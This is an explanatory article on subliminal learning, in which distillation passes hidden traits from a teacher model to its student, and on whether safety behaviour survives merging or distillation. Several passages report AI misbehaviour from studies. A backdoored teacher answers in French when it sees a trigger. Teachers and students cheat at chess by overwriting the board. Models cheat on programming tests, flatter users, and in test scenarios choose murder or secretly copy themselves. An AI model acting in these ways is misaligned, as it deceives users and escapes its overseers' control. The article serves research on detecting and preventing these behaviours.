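Distillation can weaken the refusals a student already had. It can also give the student a trait of its teacher that no reader would find in the training text. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this second effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

### The original experiment

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure, which most later studies copy:

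1. Give the teacher a standing instruction to love an animal, such as owls.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about owls.
5. Ask this student for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student, training the student on numbers the teacher wrote. The student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

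The researchers then used a misaligned teacher, and its students gave harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Live Science took the title of its article, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, from one student's reply to a user who was tired of their husband.

In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filter had missed something. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could not match them to a trait better than chance. The effect also occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model. If the numbers contained ordinary clues about owls, a different model should have been able to use them.

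### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation depends on the two models starting from the same weights. For a squared-error loss, the argument runs as follows:

1. Teacher and student both start at weights θ₀. Training the teacher adds a small change δ.
2. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J records how strongly each output depends on each weight.
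3. One small training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size.
4. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input. If the teacher's change came from one small step of training on a trait, the student's step also tends to strengthen that trait.

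Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both starting at zero. Its preference for owls is 3a + b, and one feature of the number lists it generates is a + b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises a by 0.6 and b by 0.2, so its preference rises by 2 and the number feature by 0.8. A student trained only to match the number feature raises both weights by 0.4. This matches the teacher's number feature exactly and also raises the student's preference for owls by 1.6. In a student with different initial weights, the preference for owls might be a − 3b, and the same update would lower it by 0.8.

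This proof covers only a single small training step, but real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher trained to recognise digits, while the student trained only to copy the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise.

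The student still recognised 55% of digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. On 78% of steps, its updates pointed slightly towards better digit recognition, though the average similarity was only 0.008, where 1 means identical directions. When the researchers removed that small component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student copied the spare outputs as well as before. At least in this network, the small component, repeated over many steps, accounts for nearly all of the transfer.

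### Misalignment from harmless prompts

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested a harmful trait, misalignment, rather than a liking for owls. They used chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters instead of a small digit network. They made their teachers using emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. The narrow behaviours here included giving bad medical advice and bad critiques of sports plans.

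Each student started as the original aligned model and learned from the misaligned teacher on harmless prompts, using one of the three distillation methods described earlier. When the teacher wrote the answers to the general prompts, a judge model removed any that looked misaligned. The table shows the percentage of the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct students' answers that were misaligned but coherent. The teachers averaged 83.3% and the original model averaged 6.7%.

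| Method | Trained on general prompts | Trained on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's written answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Teacher's answers and full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

On general prompts, on-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than training on the teacher's written answers did, even though the student wrote all the text. One possible reason is that the student occasionally wrote something misaligned and the teacher rewarded it. The researchers tested this by removing such answers before each update, which discarded 15–20% of the samples, but the student became just as misaligned.

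On-policy distillation had no such advantage with mathematics problems. All three methods transferred much less misalignment with these problems, although the students saw more than six times as many examples in each pass. The general prompts asked for advice, tutoring, critiques and summaries, the same kinds of task on which the teachers had learned to misbehave. Some of the larger effect with general prompts may therefore be ordinary learning from slightly bad advice that the judge missed. The mathematics results are harder to explain that way, especially in one variant where the student trained on the textbook solutions and the teacher supplied only probabilities. In that variant, 21.8% of the student's answers were misaligned.

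Askin and colleagues also separated the effect of the teacher from that of the text, using Qwen3-14B. One teacher had learned to misbehave in medical tutoring and another in summarising sports material. Each teacher supplied probabilities for answers the other had written. With the medical teacher's probabilities and the sports teacher's text, the student was misaligned on 61.5% of medical tutoring prompts. With the roles swapped, the figure was 5%. So the teacher determined where the misalignment appeared, while the mathematics comparison shows that the data affected how much of it passed to the student.

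Askin and colleagues also ran the process in reverse, using an aligned teacher and the general prompts, and all three methods restored misaligned students to nearly their original behaviour. Guo and colleagues had included harmful prompts when they restored refusals by distillation. Askin and colleagues' result suggests that broader good behaviour may return without such prompts, perhaps because their students had extensive safety training before being misaligned.

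### Transfer between different models

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found it only partly true that subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to start from identical weights. If it were fully true, a developer could avoid subliminal learning by choosing a teacher from another family. The experiments mainly used versions of Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model with 160 million parameters, that differ in their initial weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both.

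Teachers fine-tuned to prefer an animal wrote lists of numbers, and students were trained on those lists. Control students were trained on numbers from models without that preference. The table shows how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than every control, and the median gain in those runs, measured in percentage points of the probability given to the animal's name.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
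|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (Pythia 160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every condition, so none of these shared properties is necessary. But it was far weaker between different models, and the medians understate the gap because they leave out the many runs that failed. The gap was smaller among OLMo models with a billion parameters, where the effect was 9.6 points when teacher and student were the same model and 2.5 points when they had different initial weights and pretraining data. In rare cases, the effect between different Pythia models reached 86 points when they shared initial weights and 61 points when both the initial weights and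 the data order differed. The strongest of these results often needed such long training that the students became worse at ordinary text.

The pattern was different in on-policy distillation, where students continued passages of ordinary text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Pythia-160M students showed no consistent advantage when their teacher was the same model.

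This transfer may be easier to explain, however. The text never mentioned bears, but the teacher's probabilities still covered the word "bear", and a student of any model family can learn from those probabilities directly. When Tang and colleagues used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and excluded animal names, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. A filter applied only to the training text would miss this route.

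Tests on larger models mostly support the view that a shared base model matters. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), which studies fine-tuning on teachers' answers, reports much weaker transfer across models than within one. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found weak transfer between base models. They also discuss phantom transfer, in which preferences pass between model families through answers to ordinary instructions. Follow-up work found subtle traces of the preference in that text, which people and judge models could often identify.

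Tang and colleagues tested only preferences for animals, trees and colours. Nobody has yet shown in a comparable set of experiments how well misalignment passes between unrelated models.

### What carries the trait

Researchers have proposed several explanations for this transfer, some about the data and others about the student. An early one was token entanglement, the idea that making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely, and vice versa. Schrodi and colleagues later found that the trait still passed when students trained only on tokens without this link. They traced the effect instead to divergence tokens, the relatively few positions where teachers with different traits would continue a list differently. Nief and colleagues report that hiding those positions from the student eliminated the transfer.

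Tang and colleagues tested whether the order of the numbers matters. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing every number independently at those frequencies. These lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments with larger chat models, shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect. The transfer therefore depends on simple frequencies more in some models than in others.

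Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe what changes inside the student. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that someone adds to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. They calculated one for the teacher's instruction:

v_teacher = average activity with "You love cats" − average activity with a neutral instruction

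A second vector, calculated from the student's activity before and after training, pointed in a similar direction to the teacher's. When the teacher's vector was added to a model with no instruction about cats, the numbers that model wrote still passed on the preference. Removing the vector while the instructed teacher wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Removing the student's vector after training eliminated more than half of the acquired preference.

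This account also predicts which traits will pass. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector couldn't make the model prefer the animal, and students didn't acquire the preference from numbers either. The account could also explain why transfer between model families is weak, since different models represent the same concept in different directions. Vectors from OLMo made Qwen's number lists harder to predict.

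These explanations are partly compatible, because divergence tokens and number frequencies concern where the signal lies in the data, while a steering vector describes what the student learns from it. But a single vector probably doesn't explain every case, because more complicated abilities can also pass through unrelated text.

### When the teacher is more capable

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a stronger teacher. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters to count letters in lists of words, which raised its accuracy from 27% to 95%. The model then answered 11,000 ordinary instructions, and the researchers removed anything about letters or spelling. A copy of the original model trained on those answers reached 60% accuracy, while a control trained on the original model's own answers stayed at about 27%.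 A fitted steering vector reached only 49% and failed completely on counts above ten, where the student was right 11% of the time.

The researchers also tested two traits closer to misalignment. They taught one teacher a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. It answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its number lists answered in French to 23.5% of such prompts and to none with men's names. Another teacher cheated in nearly every game against a chess program, for example by overwriting the position of the pieces. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model and at most 7% for students of teachers without the cheating vector.

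The main backdoor and chess experiments gave students the teacher's probabilities as well as its numbers. With written numbers alone, transferring the backdoor took 50 times as much data and reached at most 17%. The main results therefore apply more to developers distilling their own models than to someone collecting a competitor's answers.

The letter-counting teacher was the same model as its student, except that it was better at counting letters. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on the teacher's answers instead, its accuracy stayed at about 9.5%, although Nemotron could learn letter counting when taught directly. A generally stronger teacher usually has different weights from its student and is often a different size, and transfer has been weakest under these conditions.

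Tang and colleagues did vary model size. A preference passed from Pythia-6.9B to smaller Pythia models, but the smallest, Pythia-160M, acquired little from any larger teacher, even though it passed its own preference to models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Similarly, in on-policy distillation between copies of Pythia-160M saved during pretraining, a very early copy could influence later ones, but later copies had almost no effect on the early one. A student may have to be fairly capable before it can pick up such a signal.

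None of these experiments shows misalignment passing from a generally stronger teacher to a weaker student. The risk is better established for multi-teacher on-policy distillation, where the specialist teachers usually share the student's starting weights. If a programming specialist learned to cheat on its tests during reinforcement learning, the student might learn to cheat too, even from prompts that gave no opportunity to do so.

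### Why filtering the data isn't enough

Removing every harmful answer from the training data doesn't show that the student is safe. Askin and colleagues' students became misaligned even though a judge had approved the answers, and filtering the text could not have removed what the teacher's probabilities added to correct mathematics solutions. Developers also need to test the teacher. Live Science reports that Cloud and colleagues suggest safety evaluations may also need to examine where models and data came from.

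Testing the teacher's behaviour isn't enough either. Tang and colleagues used documents to teach teachers a preference for bears, stating the preference either at the beginning or at the end of each document. The two kinds of teacher were about equally biased, but those taught with the statement at the beginning passed on much less of the bias. A backdoored teacher might also pass every test that omitted its trigger.

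Tests of the student can also miss a transferred trait. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen, with its default system prompt, on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With one adapter size, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with that prompt but in only 13% without it, close to the original model's 9%. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. A test for one trait may therefore miss another.

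Changing the training method is an uncertain defence against this transfer. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small adapter. Feng and colleagues saw a similar difference after adjusting the learning rate for each adapter size. Their students named the cat as their favourite animal 87% of the time with the smallest adapter and 3% with full training. But with much more data, full training also passed on the preference. Penalties that keep the weights close to their original values made transfer stronger.

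Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, had more success penalising changes to the model's predictions, mostly early in training. Across five models learning mathematics from animal-loving teachers, the penalty cut the average rise in the animal's probability from 3.3 points to 0.9, and the models kept nearly all of their gain on GSM8K. The same technique barely helped in Kitkana and Arora's digit network, where it lowered the student's accuracy only from 55% to 49%. Its benefit may depend on model size or the kind of trait.

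### Finding a trait nobody has named

Most defences require the developer to know which trait to look for. STIFLE, which Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, introduced, does not. It relies on the idea that a teacher's trait affects everything it writes in much the same way, while the skills involved vary from task to task. The developer has the teacher write several datasets on different tasks, fine-tunes a separate copy of the same base model on each, and records each copy's weight change Δⱼ. The suspected trait direction is then

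û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average weight change and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. Multiplying by S⁻¹ favours directions in which all the copies moved by a similar amount.

Suppose three copies moved by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in one direction and by 2, 5 and 8 in another. The average movement is five times as large in the second direction. But dividing each average by the variance of the movements gives 150 for the first direction and about 0.8 for the second, so STIFLE selects the first.

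The developer finds out what the direction means by exaggerating the change along it and reading the model's answers. In Egan and colleagues' tests, models altered this way began mentioning the teacher's favourite animal in reply to unrelated questions. A smaller adjustment removed the preference with little effect on task performance. They calculated the direction from nine tasks and tested it on a tenth, so the result was not limited to the tasks used to calculate it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only one student's adapter and compares its weights with directions that correspond to words.

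STIFLE returns a direction whether or not the teacher has a trait, so Egan and colleagues present it as a way to screen models, not certify them. They tested it only on animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B with small adapters. A trait that made the teacher better at its tasks could be mistaken for a skill and escape detection. They leave the study of backdoors to later work, because a trait that appears only after a trigger may not affect every dataset in the same way.

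## What these experiments can show about a sudden gain in capability

When an engineer merges a mathematics specialist into a chat model, the chat model gains a skill that its safety training did not account for. Soares's "sharp left turn" would pose the same problem on a far larger scale, so composing models looks like a small test of it, though the two situations differ in important ways.

| | Composition | Hypothesised capability jump |
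|---|---|---|
| Speed | One step, or one short training run | A short time or a single step |
| New safety training | Usually none | None to match the gain |
| Limit on the gain | Roughly what the donor can do | Unknown in advance |
| Source of the gain | Another model's weights or outputs | The system's own learning |
| Breadth | Usually one subject | Many fields |

A merged model seldom outperforms its better parent, so some existing model could already do nearly everything it can do, and researchers can test that model before using it as a donor. A sudden gain in capability, however, would produce abilities that no tested model has had.

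The source of a capability gain matters because the learning that produces new competence might also change a system's goals. Merging involves no learning, and in distillation a teacher model guides the learning. Reinforcement learning on hard tasks comes closer to testing this because the model finds its own solutions, but the evidence on whether safety training survives it is mixed. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites one study in which the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under further reinforcement learning for capabilities, and another in which later capability training removed some effects of alignment training.

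Autonomy may matter too. According to *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, people disagree about whether capabilities or alignment generalise further partly because they make different assumptions about how much an AI acts on its own and how much people supervise it. A chat model answering a fixed list of requests has almost no autonomy.

Improving a model in one subject also tends not to improve it much in others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found that the programming and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5 rarely improved on tasks outside their speciality. Training pretrained models to reason brought large gains in mathematics and logic, with little forgetting elsewhere. Merging with a reasoning model is therefore the composition most like a sudden gain in capability. But Harmon and colleagues caution that such gains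 often come from making better use of what a model already knows.

Experiments on small models may also miss effects that appear only in large ones. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code to see which became broadly misaligned. Only two, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, did so in both training runs. Most composition experiments use models with 70 billion parameters or fewer.

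### If refusals disappear

Suppose a merge makes a model better at mathematics, and the model then answers harmful requests that it used to refuse. This appears to support Soares, because the new ability transferred intact while the safety behaviour failed, even though nobody trained the model to comply.

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, report a result that fits this description well. They took a version of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to behave less selfishly and trained it further on harmless examples. The alignment training had made the model less likely to choose murder or secretly copy itself out in test scenarios. At its worst point, the further training undid 88% of that improvement, while the model's score on GPQA's science questions rose.

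But the model had learned nothing new. The score was only recovering from damage done by the alignment training, and the harmless examples were the model's own answers to generic requests. A likelier explanation is ordinary interference, in which changing a model's weights for any purpose can damage what they did before. (A version that had also read documents about the desired behaviour before its alignment training lost only 39% of the improvement. Both figures come from single runs.)

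Interference can occur even when a model learns no new skill. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports that safety training can weaken when someone adds random noise to a model's weights or stores them less precisely. Interference also affects behaviour unrelated to safety. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues taught a small Gemma model to assign colours to points according to an accompanying word. They then reversed the colours for words about positive emotions, and the model's accuracy for every other kind of word fell to zero.

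Such damage isn't inevitable. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on Python programming generally stayed as aligned as they had been before.

Interference can also affect some behaviours more than others. Zhou and Rodolà tracked both the bad advice that each of their misaligned adapters had learned from its training data and the broader misalignment that came with it. They mixed a medical adapter for Qwen2.5-14B with random weight changes of matched size. When the random changes made up a quarter of the mix, 67% of the bad medical advice remained but only 38% of the broader misalignment. If good behaviour works the same way, a random change could leave refusals mostly intact while weakening the wider good conduct that developers hope will accompany them. It would look as if capability had grown faster than alignment, even though the change had added no capability.

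The donor may also have supplied the compliance, as the uncensored donors did in Ma, Shi and colleagues' merges. Schreiber and Goldstein separated the effect of bad training data from that of fine-tuning by comparing each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. The models that became misaligned had learned, on average, 93% of the task by the last checkpoint before the misalignment was detectable, which is evidence against the new skill being the cause.

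Finally, the recipient's safety behaviour may have been weak from the start, as with the Mistral models whose refusals eroded even with a harmless donor. However, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it (a correlation of −0.60), although those models may have been more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

### If refusals survive

ReasonAny and MergeAlign both added skill to a model without raising its harmful response rate. Someone who doubts Soares could argue that if alignment were as shallow as he expects, at least some of it should have failed when the models became more capable.

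This argument is also inadequate, because Soares's prediction is about a system's aims, and a refusal is compatible with many aims. A model may decline to explain how to build a bomb because it has learned a stock reply to such requests. We can infer little from such a refusal about what the model would pursue if it were running a laboratory.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show how far a model's statements can differ from its choices. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, on documents describing a charter for allocating trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

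The researchers then trained a second version, replacing 2% of the decisions with ones that favoured profit over the charter. This version followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, however, the two models showed similar knowledge of the charter and endorsed it at about the same rate. Asking them only about their values would not have revealed the difference in their decisions.

Refusal scores can even make a misaligned model look safer. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes training Qwen3.6-27B on claims that contradicted its beliefs, which made it misaligned. One such model, trained on false claims about Germany's Cannabis Act, gave less harmful answers to harmful requests than a comparison model trained on true claims. Its general knowledge was intact, but it followed instructions less well, which could explain some of its apparent misalignment.

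Tests of deception and cheating give better evidence that alignment can generalise. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained two OpenAI models with the same amount of computation. For one model, they replaced 5% of the usual training data with health conversations in which the model was rewarded for beneficial behaviour. That model did better on 17 of 19 alignment tests unrelated to health. On programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, it avoided cheating 40% of the time, compared with 14% for the other model.

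This is evidence against the view that only capabilities generalise beyond their training. But the experiment added alignment training and did not produce a jump in competence, so it doesn't test whether the good behaviour would survive one.

### A design that could separate the explanations

A more informative experiment would start with a recipient that refuses reliably and make three versions of it. One gains a skill from a safe donor. Another gains it from an unsafe donor with equal skill. The third gets a placebo, a random change of the same size as the safe donor's task vector. For each weight matrix,

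τ_placebo = ‖τ_skill‖ × R/‖R‖

where R is a matrix of random numbers.

A purely random change to the weights may be too weak a comparison, because it barely overlaps with the directions that most affect the model's behaviour. One could make a second placebo by training the recipient on its own answers to generic requests, as de la Fuente and Conmy did. This moves the weights in directions typical of training without teaching a new skill.

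For a merge, the donors should be siblings of the recipient rather than descendants, because merging with a safe descendant at λ = 1 would guarantee a safe result. A safe sibling also refuses, so the merged model has a good chance of keeping its refusals. If they disappeared anyway, it would be hard to attribute the loss to the donor.

The experimenter also needs to know whether safety is more fragile than other trained behaviour. For comparison, the recipient could be taught a harmless habit before the composition. Khursheed and colleagues included two such habits, preferences for certain cheeses and for American companies, in a set of rules they taught OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The original model rarely showed either. Later reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking other rules often eroded the preference for American companies. Yet after being rewarded for cheating on programming tasks,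 the trained models still cheated less than the original on a set of short written tasks. Because some trained behaviours can survive better than others, an experimenter should track several habits.

At least one of these habits should be a refusal, such as declining to write limericks. Training on a new skill rewards the model for answering, which works against refusals but not against a habit such as preferring a certain cheese. The habit and the safety behaviour should also have similar starting rates and amounts of training, because a behaviour trained with larger weight changes can overwhelm one trained with smaller changes.

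Comparisons like these can change the conclusion. Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b with rules that included one against causing harm. When they then rewarded this model for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems, it learned to do so more slowly than the original. Halfway through that training, it gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original. A model trained without the rule against harm was slowed about as much, which suggests that the rule did not cause the slowdown.

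The tests should cover skill outside the donor's subject as well as within it, since a gain in one subject is not much like a sudden gain in overall capability. They should also include choices that reveal the model's aims, such as those where the charter conflicts with profit.

Refusals need counting request by request, as Harmon and colleagues count forgotten facts:

lost refusals = (1/N) × (number of requests refused before and answered after)

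Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 harmful requests both before and after a merge. Although the overall rate is unchanged, the merged model could still answer ten requests that the original refused. Giving the original model all 100 requests twice would show how many such changes arise by chance.

The table illustrates two possible outcomes with invented numbers. In both, the donors raise the recipient's scores in their own subject and, to a lesser extent, in other subjects.

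| Invented figures | Outcome A: refuses harm | Outcome A: declines limericks | Outcome B: refuses harm | Outcome B: declines limericks | Donor's subject | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient alone | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 40% | 50% |
| With safe donor | 72% | 70% | 71% | 94% | 60% | 57% |
| With unsafe donor | 46% | 71% | 45% | 93% | 60% | 57% |
| With placebo | 74% | 72% | 94% | 95% | 39% | 49% |

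Outcome A would point to ordinary interference. The placebo, which adds no skill, weakens refusals about as much as the safe donor does, and the limerick habit weakens equally. The unsafe donor lowers refusals by another 26 points, which would be the effect of its own willingness to comply. An experimenter who tested only the unsafe donor would see refusals fall by 49 points as skill rose, and might take this as strong support for Soares.

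Outcome B would be much more worrying. Refusals of harmful requests fall by 24 points with a safe donor but hardly at all with the placebo, and the limerick habit survives. The loss would then depend on the change that brought the skill, and would be specific to safety. We would expect roughly this result if capabilities outrun alignment, and the gain in other subjects would make the comparison with a sudden jump in capability more convincing. Even so, the result would show only that safety behaviour had failed, and the experimenter would still need the test of aims to find out whether the model had begun to pursue different aims.

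### Studies that come near this design

Zhou and Rodolà's merging experiments already include a random adapter of matched size and track two behaviours side by side. But both behaviours are harmful, and the merges were meant to dilute them, not to add skill to a safe model.

Azarbal and colleagues studied how to add capability while keeping good behaviour. They fine-tuned a small Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors. In some problems, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked the model to confirm it. The model became better at these problems and at finding remainders, a related skill the data never explicitly mentioned. It also became sycophantic, agreeing more often with users who were wrong, even about capital cities and medical advice.

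The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic only if the model gave the right answer when asked directly, so a loss of knowledge can't explain the change. A test of refusals in a merged model could use a similar check.

In a second experiment, they taught Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and tried to stop the misalignment from spreading to other subjects. Across the two experiments, they compared seven methods of limiting the unwanted behaviour, each using a small set of examples of good behaviour. The examples for the mathematics model showed an assistant correcting users who were wrong about capital cities, and those for the medical model were about 300 helpful and harmless answers.

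Simply mixing the good examples into the training data did not prevent the medical model's misalignment from spreading. Giving those examples more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the intended task. A simple penalty worked better:

L = L_task + β × D

where D is the KL divergence between the model's current and original predictions on the good examples, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For the mathematics model, the best balance came from gradient projection, which removes the part of each training step that overlaps with what the model would learn from the good examples. Results for that model varied widely over six runs, however. Safe LoRA, which had mixed success as a repair for refusals, did poorly in both experiments.

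Azarbal and colleagues found a consistent trade-off between capability and alignment, but greater competence may not be the cause. Models trained on the mathematics data learned to agree with users because the users in that data were never wrong. Similar problems in which users were sometimes wrong might have taught the same mathematics without the sycophancy. The experiments also had no placebo and did not measure refusals.

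No study from 2026 appears to have used merging or distillation explicitly to simulate a capability jump. The closest is *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, in which Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) tried to pass on a teacher model's mathematical skill to a student that was weaker at mathematics, without passing on an unwanted trait. The teacher was a Qwen3 model with a standing instruction to love a particular animal, and the student was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers removed any of the teacher's answers that mentioned animals, then trained the student on its remaining answers to competition problems and ordinary requests.

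The table shows the student's mathematical accuracy and how often it named the teacher's animal as its favourite, averaged over three animals.

| Training data | Mathematics | Named the teacher's animal |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 answers, each used once | 77% | 34% |
| 1,000 answers, each used 16 times | About the same | 2% |
| Prompts reworded by the student | 78% | 22% |
| Answers reworded in sections | 73% | 11% |
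| Answers reworded as a whole | 53% | 5% |

The student could therefore learn the skill without picking up most of the trait. Training repeatedly on a few answers kept the mathematical skill and removed nearly all of the preference, perhaps because the student memorised particular wordings instead of picking up the hidden signal. Telling the student during training that it loved the animal, then removing that instruction, also worked well. But this required the researchers to name the trait precisely, which developers couldn't do for a form of misalignment they hadn't identified.

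An animal preference is a much simpler trait than misalignment, and the student may have learned only to mention the animal's name more often. Prasanna and colleagues did not use misaligned teachers because the ones they had made were too poor at mathematics to teach it. Making safe and unsafe donors that are equally skilled may therefore be one of the harder parts of a controlled experiment.
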